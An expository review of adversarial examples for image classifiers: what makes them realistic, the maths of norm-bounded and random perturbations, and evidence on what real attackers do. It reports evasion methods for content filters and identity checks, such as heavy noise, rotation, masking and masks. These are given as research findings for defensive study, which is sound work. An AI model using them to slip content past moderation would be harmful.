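# Realistic adversarial inputs for image classifiers: pixel-level perturbations and scene-level edits

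## What makes an adversarial image realistic?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "shark", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its test error, the share of wrong answers on labelled photographs kept out of training. The field's standard collection is ImageNet, whose most common version sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

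A low test error only applies to photographs like those in the test set. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that test sets tend to contain clean views of typical objects, while people with phones take unusual pictures. Goodfellow's example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model of the time tagged only as "material". A classifier's deployment distribution, meaning the kinds of images it receives in use and how often each occurs, can differ a good deal from the test set.

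In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a classifier got right and computed changes to the pixel values, too small for a person to notice, that made it answer wrongly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known demonstration, in which adding a faint computed pattern to a photograph of a panda changes a classifier's answer to "gibbon".

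Many papers still define an adversarial example as a small perturbation of an image the classifier handles correctly. OpenAI proposed a broader definition that covers any input an attacker builds on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers the broad definition and counts the apple in the bag, because its context was chosen to fool the model. On this view, an adversarial example can be designed or selected, and it need not resemble any other input. It also counts if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attempts counted, every classifier's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition.

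The broad definition covers images ranging from a photograph with invisible noise to a picture of something that has never existed. Papers across this range describe their images as "realistic" or "natural", but often use these words differently.

### Two ways to change an image

We can write an image of a scene as x = R(s), where s lists the scene's properties (the objects, their shapes, materials and positions, the background, the light, the weather, and the camera's position and direction) and R turns that list into pixel values. R can be a physical camera or a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) use a simpler version of this formula, in which the image depends on lighting and the objects' geometry. They chose it because pixels in a natural image measure light that has interacted with a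 physical scene.

Someone who wants to fool a classifier can work on either side of R:

- A pixel-level perturbation leaves the scene alone and adds computed numbers to the finished picture, giving R(s) + d, where the size of d is at most some small limit ε (epsilon).
- A scene-level edit changes the list and takes the picture again, giving R(s′). The edit has to leave the correct label as it was.

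Any scene-level edit can also be written as a pixel perturbation, R(s′) − R(s), the difference between the images rendered after and before the edit. But moving a tree changes thousands of pixel values by far more than the usual ε, and hardly any of the small perturbations an attacker could compute equal the difference between two rendered scenes.

An image can be written as R(s′) and still look unrealistic. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019) altered the colour, position, orientation and shape of cars in road scenes, along with the weather and the foliage, to fool an object detector. Large changes to the shape distorted the cars until they no longer looked like vehicles. Changes to different properties, such as rotation and weather, also have no natural common unit, so the researchers set a separate step size for each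 property (0.25 for weather, 0.05 for colour, 0.01 for rotation) after three people had judged the results by eye.

### The norm ball in numbers

Pixel-level perturbations can be measured in a common unit. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1.

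A norm expresses the size of a change to all these numbers as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm ball around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it.

A common choice is the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255, so that no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. If every value moves by the full amount, the L2 distance is

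(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2,

and no image in the ball lies further away than that. One of the oldest attacks goes straight to this limit. The fast gradient sign method calculates, for each of the 150,528 values, whether raising it slightly would make the classifier's answer worse or better, and then moves the value by ε in the harmful direction. The result lies 12.2 from the original, or a little less where a value was already near pure black or white.

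Nobody would notice if the whole picture shifted sideways by one pixel. But each pixel would take its neighbour's value, and the two can differ greatly at an edge. If one value in twenty lies on an edge and changes by 0.2, and nothing else changes, the largest change is more than six times the permitted 8/255, and the L2 distance is 0.2 × √7,526, or about 17. A picture of a clear sky might stay inside the ball, while a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide would move by 388, the largest possible distance between two images of this size.

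Shifting a 224-pixel-wide image by one pixel barely changes the scene. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, it corresponds to turning the camera by about a quarter of a degree. So a tiny change in the scene s can be a large change in the image x. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that images can look alike without being close in norm, even though images that are close in norm do look alike.

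Classifiers can fail in the region that the ball leaves out. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved ImageNet pictures by a single pixel, without searching for a harmful direction, and counted how often a network's top answer changed. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the rate on ordinary crops was 6 percent in one trained copy and 14 percent in another. When they placed a small version of the picture inside a black frame and moved that, the rates were 20 and 29 percent. Engstrom and colleagues did search. They tried 775 combinations of shift and rotation on each picture, up to about a tenth of its width and 30 degrees, and kept any that fooled the classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76 to 31 percent. (Their rotated pictures have black corners, which a tilted camera would not produce.)

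The ball also includes changes that people can see. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that noise within the limit can be obvious on a clean, even surface. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a direct test in which participants strengthened different kinds of change to the same image until each became just noticeable. The thresholds differed in each of the usual norms, but they would have matched in one of them if people judged changes by that norm.

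Researchers popularized the norm ball as a way to label altered images, not to make the changes imperceptible. A researcher who alters a million test images cannot pay people to relabel them all, but an altered image that stays close enough to a labelled one can keep its label. Goodfellow describes the norm ball as a toy game for this purpose and adds that ε should be as large as possible while the labels stay correct.

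The choice of norm affects whether a small perturbation preserves what an image shows. Among small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with random noise added was 4.8 from its clean original. An L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a 9. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. Whether norm-bounded perturbations resemble what real attackers do is a separate dispute.

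### Three sets of errors

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give formal definitions that separate the cases. Let f be the classifier and O an oracle, an ideal human judge who always gives the correct label. Let I be all the images that the classifier accepts and N the natural images among them. Then:

- Unrestricted adversarial images: all x in I with f(x) ≠ O(x).
- Constrained adversarial images: all x + d in I, with x in N and ‖d‖ ≤ ε, for which f(x + d) ≠ O(x + d).
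- Natural adversarial images, or natural errors: all x in N with f(x) ≠ O(x).

Every natural error is a constrained adversarial image with d = 0, and every constrained adversarial image is also an unrestricted one. "Unrestricted" here means only that nothing limits the distance to a starting image. Even a badly pasted collage counts as an unrestricted adversarial image if people agree on what it shows and the classifier gets it wrong.

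The nesting depends on whether the classifier must get the starting image right. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) requires this in the constrained case. Setting d = 0 then no longer works, and a photograph that the classifier has always got wrong belongs to the constrained set only if some correctly classified test image lies within ε of it. The stricter definition suits the panda example, which is interesting because such a small change altered the classifier's answer. It suits natural errors badly because they have no starting image.

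In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five online workers, took the majority label, and offered an "N/A" button for pictures that belonged to no class. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule, under which an image of a bird or a bicycle counts only if every judge agrees on the label. Goodfellow's apple would probably not count under that rule, because his family could tell that the bag held fruit but were not sure that it was an apple.

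### Five meanings of "realistic"

Membership in these sets settles whether the classifier is wrong. It leaves open whether anyone should expect to meet the image. As late as 2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) still found no systematic framework for defining how realistic an attack is. At least five claims go under the word:

- The image looks like a photograph. A viewer who sees it alone would not suspect editing or computer generation.
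- The label survives. People would still give the changed image its original correct label.
- The scene is physically possible. Some arrangement of real objects and light in front of a real camera would give this picture.
- The scene is likely in deployment. Pictures of this kind reach the classifier often enough to matter.
- The error recurs on a real photograph. If someone builds or finds the scene and photographs it, the classifier gets that wrong too.

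Researchers separate some of these requirements. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), on attacks that imitate damage to physical objects, lists photorealism and physical plausibility separately. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define unrestricted adversarial examples as label-preserving, and also require that viewers rate the altered images as hardly more modified than the originals. This standard is relative to the collection the originals came from, so it differs from photorealism. ImageNet's pictures are old, often low in resolution and unevenly lit, so a glossy altered image might fail where one that keeps those flaws passes.

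People most often go wrong when they claim that an image is likely, because likelihood applies to kinds of scene, not to single pictures. Any exact set of 150,528 pixel values is extremely improbable, even if it comes from an ordinary photograph. A kind of scene adds its frequency multiplied by the classifier's error rate on it to the overall error rate in use. If fallen signs make up one in 10,000 pictures of stop signs and the classifier misses all of them, they add 0.01 percentage points. A single wet sign at dusk would not make a striking figure in a paper, but if such signs make up one in 20 pictures and the classifier misses a tenth of them, they add 0.5 points, fifty times as much.

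Four images show how far the claims come apart.

| Image | Looks like a photograph | Label survives | Scene possible | Likely in deployment | Error recurs on a real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with computed noise | Yes | Yes | The sign, yes; the noise, hardly | The sign, yes; the noise, only if someone adds it | Not on the plain photograph |
| Fallen stop sign | Yes | Depends on the view | Yes | Now and then | Easy to check |
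| Shark on sand | Yes, if the generator is good | Yes | Yes | Depends on the use | Easy to check |
| Purple monkey | Possibly | Yes | With dye or coloured light | Almost never | Hard to check |

The noisy stop sign looks realistic, has the right label, and depicts an ordinary scene, but its pixels are unrealistic. Without the noise, the classifier is right again, because the attacker started from an image it classified correctly. Such noise can also be added to the physical world. OpenAI cites work in which researchers printed adversarial images on plain paper, photographed them with a phone, and still fooled a classifier, which mistook a washer for a safe. But the printed sheet is an object in front of the camera, so the attacker has now changed the scene s.

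The fallen sign comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which prints an unaltered photograph of one and remarks that this "attack" already happens in the wild. As a road hazard, it is the most realistic of the four examples, but whether it causes a classifier error depends on the camera's view. If the camera looks down on the sign lying in the grass, the right label is still "stop sign". If the camera looks along the road at windscreen height, the picture may contain no visible sign. In that case the correct label has changed along with the scene, and a classifier that reports no sign is right, even though the car drives through the junction.

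Collins and colleagues use the shark to illustrate a shortcut, in which a classifier that has learned to treat open water as a cue for "shark" may misclassify a shark on sand. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which collects unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong, describes the same shortcut with cows and green pasture. How much the error matters depends on what the classifier is used for. Stranded sharks are rare in holiday photos, but nearly every shark in the images from a system that logs the catch at a fishing port would be out of the water. If an image generator produced the picture, anyone can check whether the classifier makes the same error on real photographs of sharks on beaches.

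The purple monkey's label is easier to defend than its plausibility. People sort objects by shape more than by colour, and *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) relies on this to recolour images while keeping their labels. There are exceptions, depending on the list of labels. "Granny Smith" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an apple recoloured red no longer belongs to it. As for plausibility, Fazlija and colleagues observe that a background wall looks natural in many colours but a person or the sky in very few, and a monkey is surely closer to the person. The fur, shadows and focus may all be flawless, and a viewer may reject the picture only because they know monkeys aren't purple. Testing whether the error recurs outside the edited image would require dyeing a monkey or putting one under a purple lamp. An error on this image is decent evidence that the classifier relies on colour,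 but almost no evidence of how often it will fail on real monkeys.

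## Can pixel-level perturbations arise by chance?

Images contain changes unrelated to the scene even when nobody is attacking the classifier. The sensor adds grain, a moving hand blurs the picture, compression removes fine detail, and software sometimes damages a file. If a faint computed pattern can make a classifier fail, one of these processes might produce a similar pattern by accident. We can calculate how likely that is for the simplest kind of classifier.

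### Random signs and worst-case signs

A linear classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Say it answers "shark" when the score is positive. Take a shark picture with a positive score, and let every pixel value move up or down by ε. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every term now pushes the score down, and the total drop is

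ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. No other perturbation within the limit lowers the score further.

If a coin toss decides each sign, some terms raise the score, others lower it, and on average they cancel. Because the tosses are independent, the variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The typical shift (the standard deviation) is the square root of that, ε‖w‖₂.

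The attacker's advantage over the coin is therefore ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. If the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Then ‖w‖₁ is about nσ√(2/π), ‖w‖₂ is about σ√n, and the ratio is

√(2n/π) ≈ 310 for n = 150,528.

With other weights, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, to √n = 388, when all the weights have the same magnitude.

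Suppose an attacker can barely flip the shark picture's label by changing every value by one of the 255 steps. A perturbation with random signs would have to change every value by 310 steps, more than the whole range, to flip the label even one time in six. Making more random attempts hardly helps, because even among a billion random one-step perturbations, the most harmful shifts the score only about six times as far as a typical one, which is 2 percent of the attacker's shift.

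### Curved boundaries and correlated noise

The images at which a classifier's answer changes form its decision boundary. This boundary is flat for a linear classifier, but a neural network's can bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds if the boundary bends little enough near the image. A random perturbation then needs about √n times the L2 length of the shortest one that works. (This is 388 instead of 310 because an attacker with a limit on total length can spend more of it on the pixels that matter most.)

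Experiments on four networks tested the theory by searching for the smallest fooling perturbation within a random selection of directions. Even when the search covered only 1 percent of the dimensions, the average result was within 10 percent of the prediction. The perturbation it found was also only about ten times as long as the smallest one across all directions, so an attacker restricted to a few directions can still do well. But finding such a perturbation requires a search, which a camera sensor does not perform.

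The coin tosses are harder to defend as a model of the changes cameras introduce. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that noise may be stronger in the dark parts of an image and that motion blur may depend on an object's speed. Blur and compression also change neighbouring pixels together, and such changes can line up with the weights. If every weight is positive, darkening the whole image by ε is as harmful as the best attack. Training doesn't produce random weights either, and networks respond to the edges and textures that blur removes. So the figure of 310 applies to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, not to every accidental change.

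### Why a classifier can look stable

The linear model also does not specify how far typical images lie from the boundary. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this. In its basic model, the images of each class lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and their density is never more than A times that of an even spread over the ball. The centres of the two balls are 2g apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them.

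When g is small, the balls overlap almost completely, and one might expect the classifier to guess. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator runs. Nearly every image is therefore about g away from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier is accurate, and yet a perturbation slightly longer than g can flip almost any image. For a random perturbation of length up to δ, the chance of an error is at most

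A(1 − (g/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Sutton and colleagues extend the result to more general data and to boundaries that bend, as long as their slope is limited.

The theorem assumes a gap between the classes. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, the chance of a random flip stayed above a fixed positive value however large n became. The theorem also assumes that the total length of the noise is fixed. The total length of grain with a given strength per pixel grows in proportion to √n, and Sutton and colleagues warn that this affects the result.

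In experiments, they measured the smallest perturbation along one computed direction that fooled the classifier on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The table gives the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the predicted class. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs and Fashion-MNIST of small pictures of clothing. The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems.

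| Images | Values per image | Open to attack | Flipped at 2× | Flipped at 5× | Flipped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

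The risk from a single draw is lower than the large figures in the last column. Among the pictures counted as flipped at 10×, one cat fooled the network in 83 of the 2,000 draws and one aeroplane in only 4.

The ImageNet networks resist random noise best, as the theory predicts for larger images, but they still fail far more often than they would if the boundary were flat. With a flat boundary and noise ten times as long as the distance to it, the chance of crossing is at most ½ × 0.99^(n/2), which is about one in ten million for CIFAR-10 and less than one in 10³⁰⁰ for ImageNet. The networks may fail more often because their boundaries bend more than the simple model assumes. The attack may also have overestimated the distance to the nearest error, since it tried only one direction per image.

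### Noise strong enough to matter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, limited the change to each pixel value, which is closer to how grain behaves. They tested a standard network that classifies 95 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attacks within a limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise within the same limit left 97.6 percent of its correct answers unchanged.

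The other 2.4 percent failed, so random noise inside the norm ball can change a classifier's answer, at least on small images. These failures were concentrated in a few images, with about 5 percent of the correctly classified images flipping in more than a tenth of the random draws. Failure became common with stronger noise, and at a limit of 0.12, or about 31 of the 255 steps, only 47 percent of the correct answers stayed correct.

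For Gaussian noise, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two kinds of failure with a formula. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong (less than half), and σ is the noise's standard deviation per pixel value, the nearest error lies at distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves lie about 5.5 away if the image is from CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this relation, so the existence of tiny adversarial perturbations is roughly what we should expect from a classifier that sometimes fails in heavy noise.

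If the noise is a tenth as strong (σ = 0.01), the same boundary is 23 standard deviations away, and the formula gives a chance of error below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

In an ImageNet example from Ford and colleagues, one in 1,000 noisy copies of a panda image was classified as a "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08, or about 20 steps. The noise had a length of about 31, while an attack caused an error with a perturbation of length 0.19. Both errors belonged to the same connected region in the two-dimensional slice that they plotted. Random noise can therefore produce errors in the same region as an attacker's, but here it had to be more than 160 times as long as the attack's perturbation, and anyone would see it as grain.

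Ford and colleagues list other accidental causes of error, including blur, pixelation and changes in brightness. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, tested six kinds of change: stretching, wavy distortion, a large dot covering part of the picture, noise, blur and faded colour. They adjusted each until it lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by 10 points, while keeping the images recognizable to people. Because they chose the strengths to produce this drop, the result doesn't show how often such damage occurs in use. They also write that adversarial perturbations are rare in practice, which is plausible, but they didn't measure this.

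Estimating the risk in a particular application requires knowing which accidents happen there. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) proposes describing the likely noise, measurement errors and processing errors as a probability distribution for each input, drawing many samples from it, and counting how often the prediction changes. The paper argues that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is no substitute for this. In the linear model, for example, an image can lie very close to the boundary in a direction in which no accident would move it. The sampling method only suits inputs with few dimensions, such as the weather measurements in the paper's example of predicting fog at an airport.

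### Photographs that are already near the boundary

Image classifiers get some unmodified photographs wrong by only a very small margin. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 networks on a large collection of celebrity portraits. Each network judged one attribute, such as whether the person was young or had a big nose. The researchers then ran all 40 networks on 1,000 random training images and, for each of the 40,000 judgements, looked for a small computed change to the image that would reverse it. They used a similarity score, not human viewers, to decide whether a change was imperceptible.

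Their better method could correct 2,753 wrong judgements, about 7 percent of all 40,000, and turn 13,268 correct judgements into wrong ones. They report that nearly 73 percent of the misclassified training images could be corrected this way, and call such images "natural adversarial images". The term doesn't cover all natural errors, some of which may lie far from any decision boundary.

More training didn't remove the problem. After two passes through the training data, the researchers could correct 2,918 wrong judgements. When training was complete, a small change could still reverse 1,639 of these, and new cases had replaced most of the others.

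The labels may explain part of this. Rozsa and colleagues note that facial attributes vary continuously, but the networks had to answer yes or no, so many faces are bound to fall near the dividing line. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar pattern in ordinary test errors on an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. These errors tended to lie close to the boundary, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial errors, however, turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only images that the task itself could produce removed 90 percent of the adversarial errors.

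Rozsa and colleagues computed their corrections from the network's gradients, the same information an attacker uses, and random noise of the same size would rarely have corrected the photographs. The 73 percent therefore doesn't prove that cameras produce adversarial perturbations by accident. If a small change d corrects a photograph x, then x is the corrected picture plus the small perturbation −d, but no camera took the corrected picture. The network gets the original photograph wrong because of where that face falls relative to the boundary, and the error doesn't require any special pattern in the grain.

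If one of these photographs lies within one or two typical noise shifts of the boundary, though, grain may cause two shots taken a moment apart to get different labels. In the linear model with Gaussian weights, that zone is less than 1 percent as wide as the one an attacker can reach with changes of the same size. Visible grain, blur or a change in brightness can also cause errors on images farther from the boundary. But when a classifier gets a picture right by a wide margin and then fails because of a faint, noise-like pattern, somebody probably computed the pattern.

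## Do attackers use pixel-level perturbations?

An attacker could in principle use a faint pixel-level perturbation to get a banned picture past a filter or to hide a road sign from a car. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any real attacker would do this. They were criticizing papers that proposed defences against small perturbations, of which they counted well over fifty. Nearly all of these papers assumed that the attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier then misclassifies it. Many of them presented the work as a contribution to security.

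### What attackers are free to submit

The critique starts from the premise that a security claim needs a plausible attacker, with a goal and with limits on what they know and can do. A defence is only worthwhile if it stops something such an attacker would try. Another premise is that attackers differ in how freely they can choose what to submit to the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of this freedom and look for realistic cases of each.

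| Level of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody could tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a genuine input | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera that looks for banned visitors |
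| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Some attackers don't need to stay close to an original image. People watching a pirated boxing match will accept a heavily altered picture as long as they can follow the fight, and pirates do crop the picture or film a television screen. A banned visitor trying to get past face recognition has no starting image to match. The guards don't know the faces on the banned list, so the visitor can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Spammers often make their images from scratch.

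Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product, service or system that fits the top row and found none. Attackers often gain from being hard to notice, since they can deny what they did or keep doing it for longer. But if an invisible change failed, any of the attackers in these scenarios could make a visible one or start from a different picture, and a defence built for the norm ball may not stop either.

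The paper's failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists, and the paper describes its scenarios as sketches. One good counterexample would reopen the question. The conclusion also applies only to security, and the paper acknowledges that there may be other reasons to study small perturbations.

### Cheaper ways to do the same harm

The last premise is that an attacker who has an easier way to reach the same goal will probably take it, even if it involves no machine learning.

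The stop sign was the most common motivating example in the papers reviewed. Researchers had put stickers on stop signs to make a classifier misread them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes effort and expertise and may not work on the system inside a given car. Anyone can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over also still works when the light or viewing angle changes. An attacker who wants a crash doesn't care whether a missing sign counts as a classifier error. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because wind can also knock signs over.

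Other popular examples are similarly weak because a person often checks the result. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but staff may review the photograph, and a spray that makes the plate unreadable to everyone works better. A forger could make a cash machine misread the amount on a cheque, but a bank teller checking it will see the mismatch. Someone who wants to pass as an authorized employee could wear printed glasses that fool the face-recognition system, but a good prosthetic mask might fool both the system and a human guard. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, also finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

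### Submitting a picture the classifier already gets wrong

The cheapest attack on a classifier may be to change nothing. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for an error. If the classifier gets a share p of such images wrong and the attempts are independent, the first error comes after 1/p attempts on average. At an error rate of 5 percent, that is 20 attempts. The chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is

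1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent,

and it takes 59 attempts to reach 95 percent.

Many of the defences in the review reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who tries such images until one is misclassified. A defence that raises the error rate from 5 to 10 percent halves the average number of attempts from 20 to 10. The paper's real-life example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise posted photographs on Twitter that had fooled the app, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

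An attacker who has to keep a particular image can still change it by more than ε. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which was built to resist small perturbations, by drawing a straight line at a random angle across each picture. People could still read the digits, but the classifier made an error after a median of six attempts. The attack used no knowledge of how the classifier worked.

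The test set attack only works for an attacker who will settle for any error. Someone who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person can't swap it for a picture of somebody else. Also, if a platform closes an account after the first banned upload, 20 failed attempts could use up 20 accounts.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument and explains why in a separate subsection. In his view, the error rate on a standard test set is a poor guide to security, because it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between classifiers. The fast gradient sign method leads an attacker straight to an error on most undefended classifiers, however rare such images are among all possible ones. He suggests weighing ordinary errors against errors under attack by how often attackers turn up. Let q be the share of inputs that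 come from an attacker. A defence then reduces the total number of errors if

q × (errors it prevents under attack) > (1 − q) × (errors it adds on ordinary images),

with both kinds of error counted per image. In the comparison he cites, one defended classifier beat the undefended one only if q was at least 7.1 percent. At that point, the defence must prevent about 13 errors per hundred attacks for each error it adds per hundred ordinary images. The calculation also assumes that the attackers use the small perturbations the defence was trained on.

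### Evasive images on two Chinese platforms

To find out what attackers do in practice, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected pornographic advertising images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both sites prohibit such images, so advertisers want ones that automatic filters pass but customers still recognize.

The researchers downloaded 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018. Their program first looked for text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details. It then located each person in the picture and checked that region separately, because advertisers who hide everything lose their audience. Finally, it ran four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the image if at least one missed it.

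This produced 4,353 evasive images, about one in 930. In a test on 500 hand-labelled images, the program found 85 percent of the evasive ones, and 91 percent of the images it flagged were evasive. Half of the test images were evasive, so the 91 percent may not hold where such images are rare. All four detectors missed 35.6 percent of the images in the final set.

| Alteration | Share of evasive images |
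|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlap with another picture | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because advertisers combined alterations, with 816 images showing at least three kinds.

Noise tops the list, but it is very different from a computed perturbation. It is plainly visible, and an attacker can add it without knowing anything about the detector. Yuan and colleagues also tested the alterations on 250 ordinary pornographic images. The weakest noise they tried had a variance of 0.083. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.29, or about 73 of the 255 steps, compared with a typical limit of 8 for computed perturbations. Even this noise made the Google and Yahoo detectors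 much less reliable. Advertisers have no reason to mind noise this heavy as long as the picture still attracts customers.

Other results from the same test suggest that attackers could find a detector's weakness by trial and error. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees helped it evade the detectors, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees barely helped. A green tint was more effective than a red one, probably because the detectors relied on skin colour. In the largest advertising campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were altered versions of one picture.

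Yuan and colleagues then searched their collection for images with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check whether their program could detect such images, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's detector, and all of them got past it. Their program detected 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of visible alterations.

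That check makes the negative result much more convincing, but the search could still have missed an advertiser who targeted a single platform's filter. It only considered images that had fooled all four detectors, and a perturbation computed against one may not transfer to the other three. The data also come from only two platforms, both in China. A smaller check of about 80,000 images on Twitter found only six evasive advertisements. The researchers attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

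### Fraud and phishing

Other recorded attacks also mostly used simple methods. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reviews attempts to fool ID.me, a company that checks people's identities for state benefit offices. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of somebody else. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. All of these methods change who or what the image shows. Deepfakes are made by computer, but they replace a face instead of adding faint noise to it.

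Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked directly for attackers who calculate how each input value affects a model's answer. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them web pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about. The detector judges a page partly by its appearance, so a criminal might try to alter the page's images. Among these pages, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, and the methods were cropping, masking and blurring. (The number of uncertain pages is less clear: NIST gives 4,600, while the researchers' slides mention 9,000 for July 2022 alone.)

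This result covers only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a computed attack that made the detector confident a phishing page was harmless. The incident database is also incomplete, because companies can only report attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

They also argue that researchers mismeasure an attacker's effort, because papers usually count the attacker's queries to the model and leave out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

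Lists of "real-world" attacks can give a different impression because they mix crimes with research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. NIST makes the same distinction for several entries in the catalogue, where researchers found a weakness but no attack in the wild followed.

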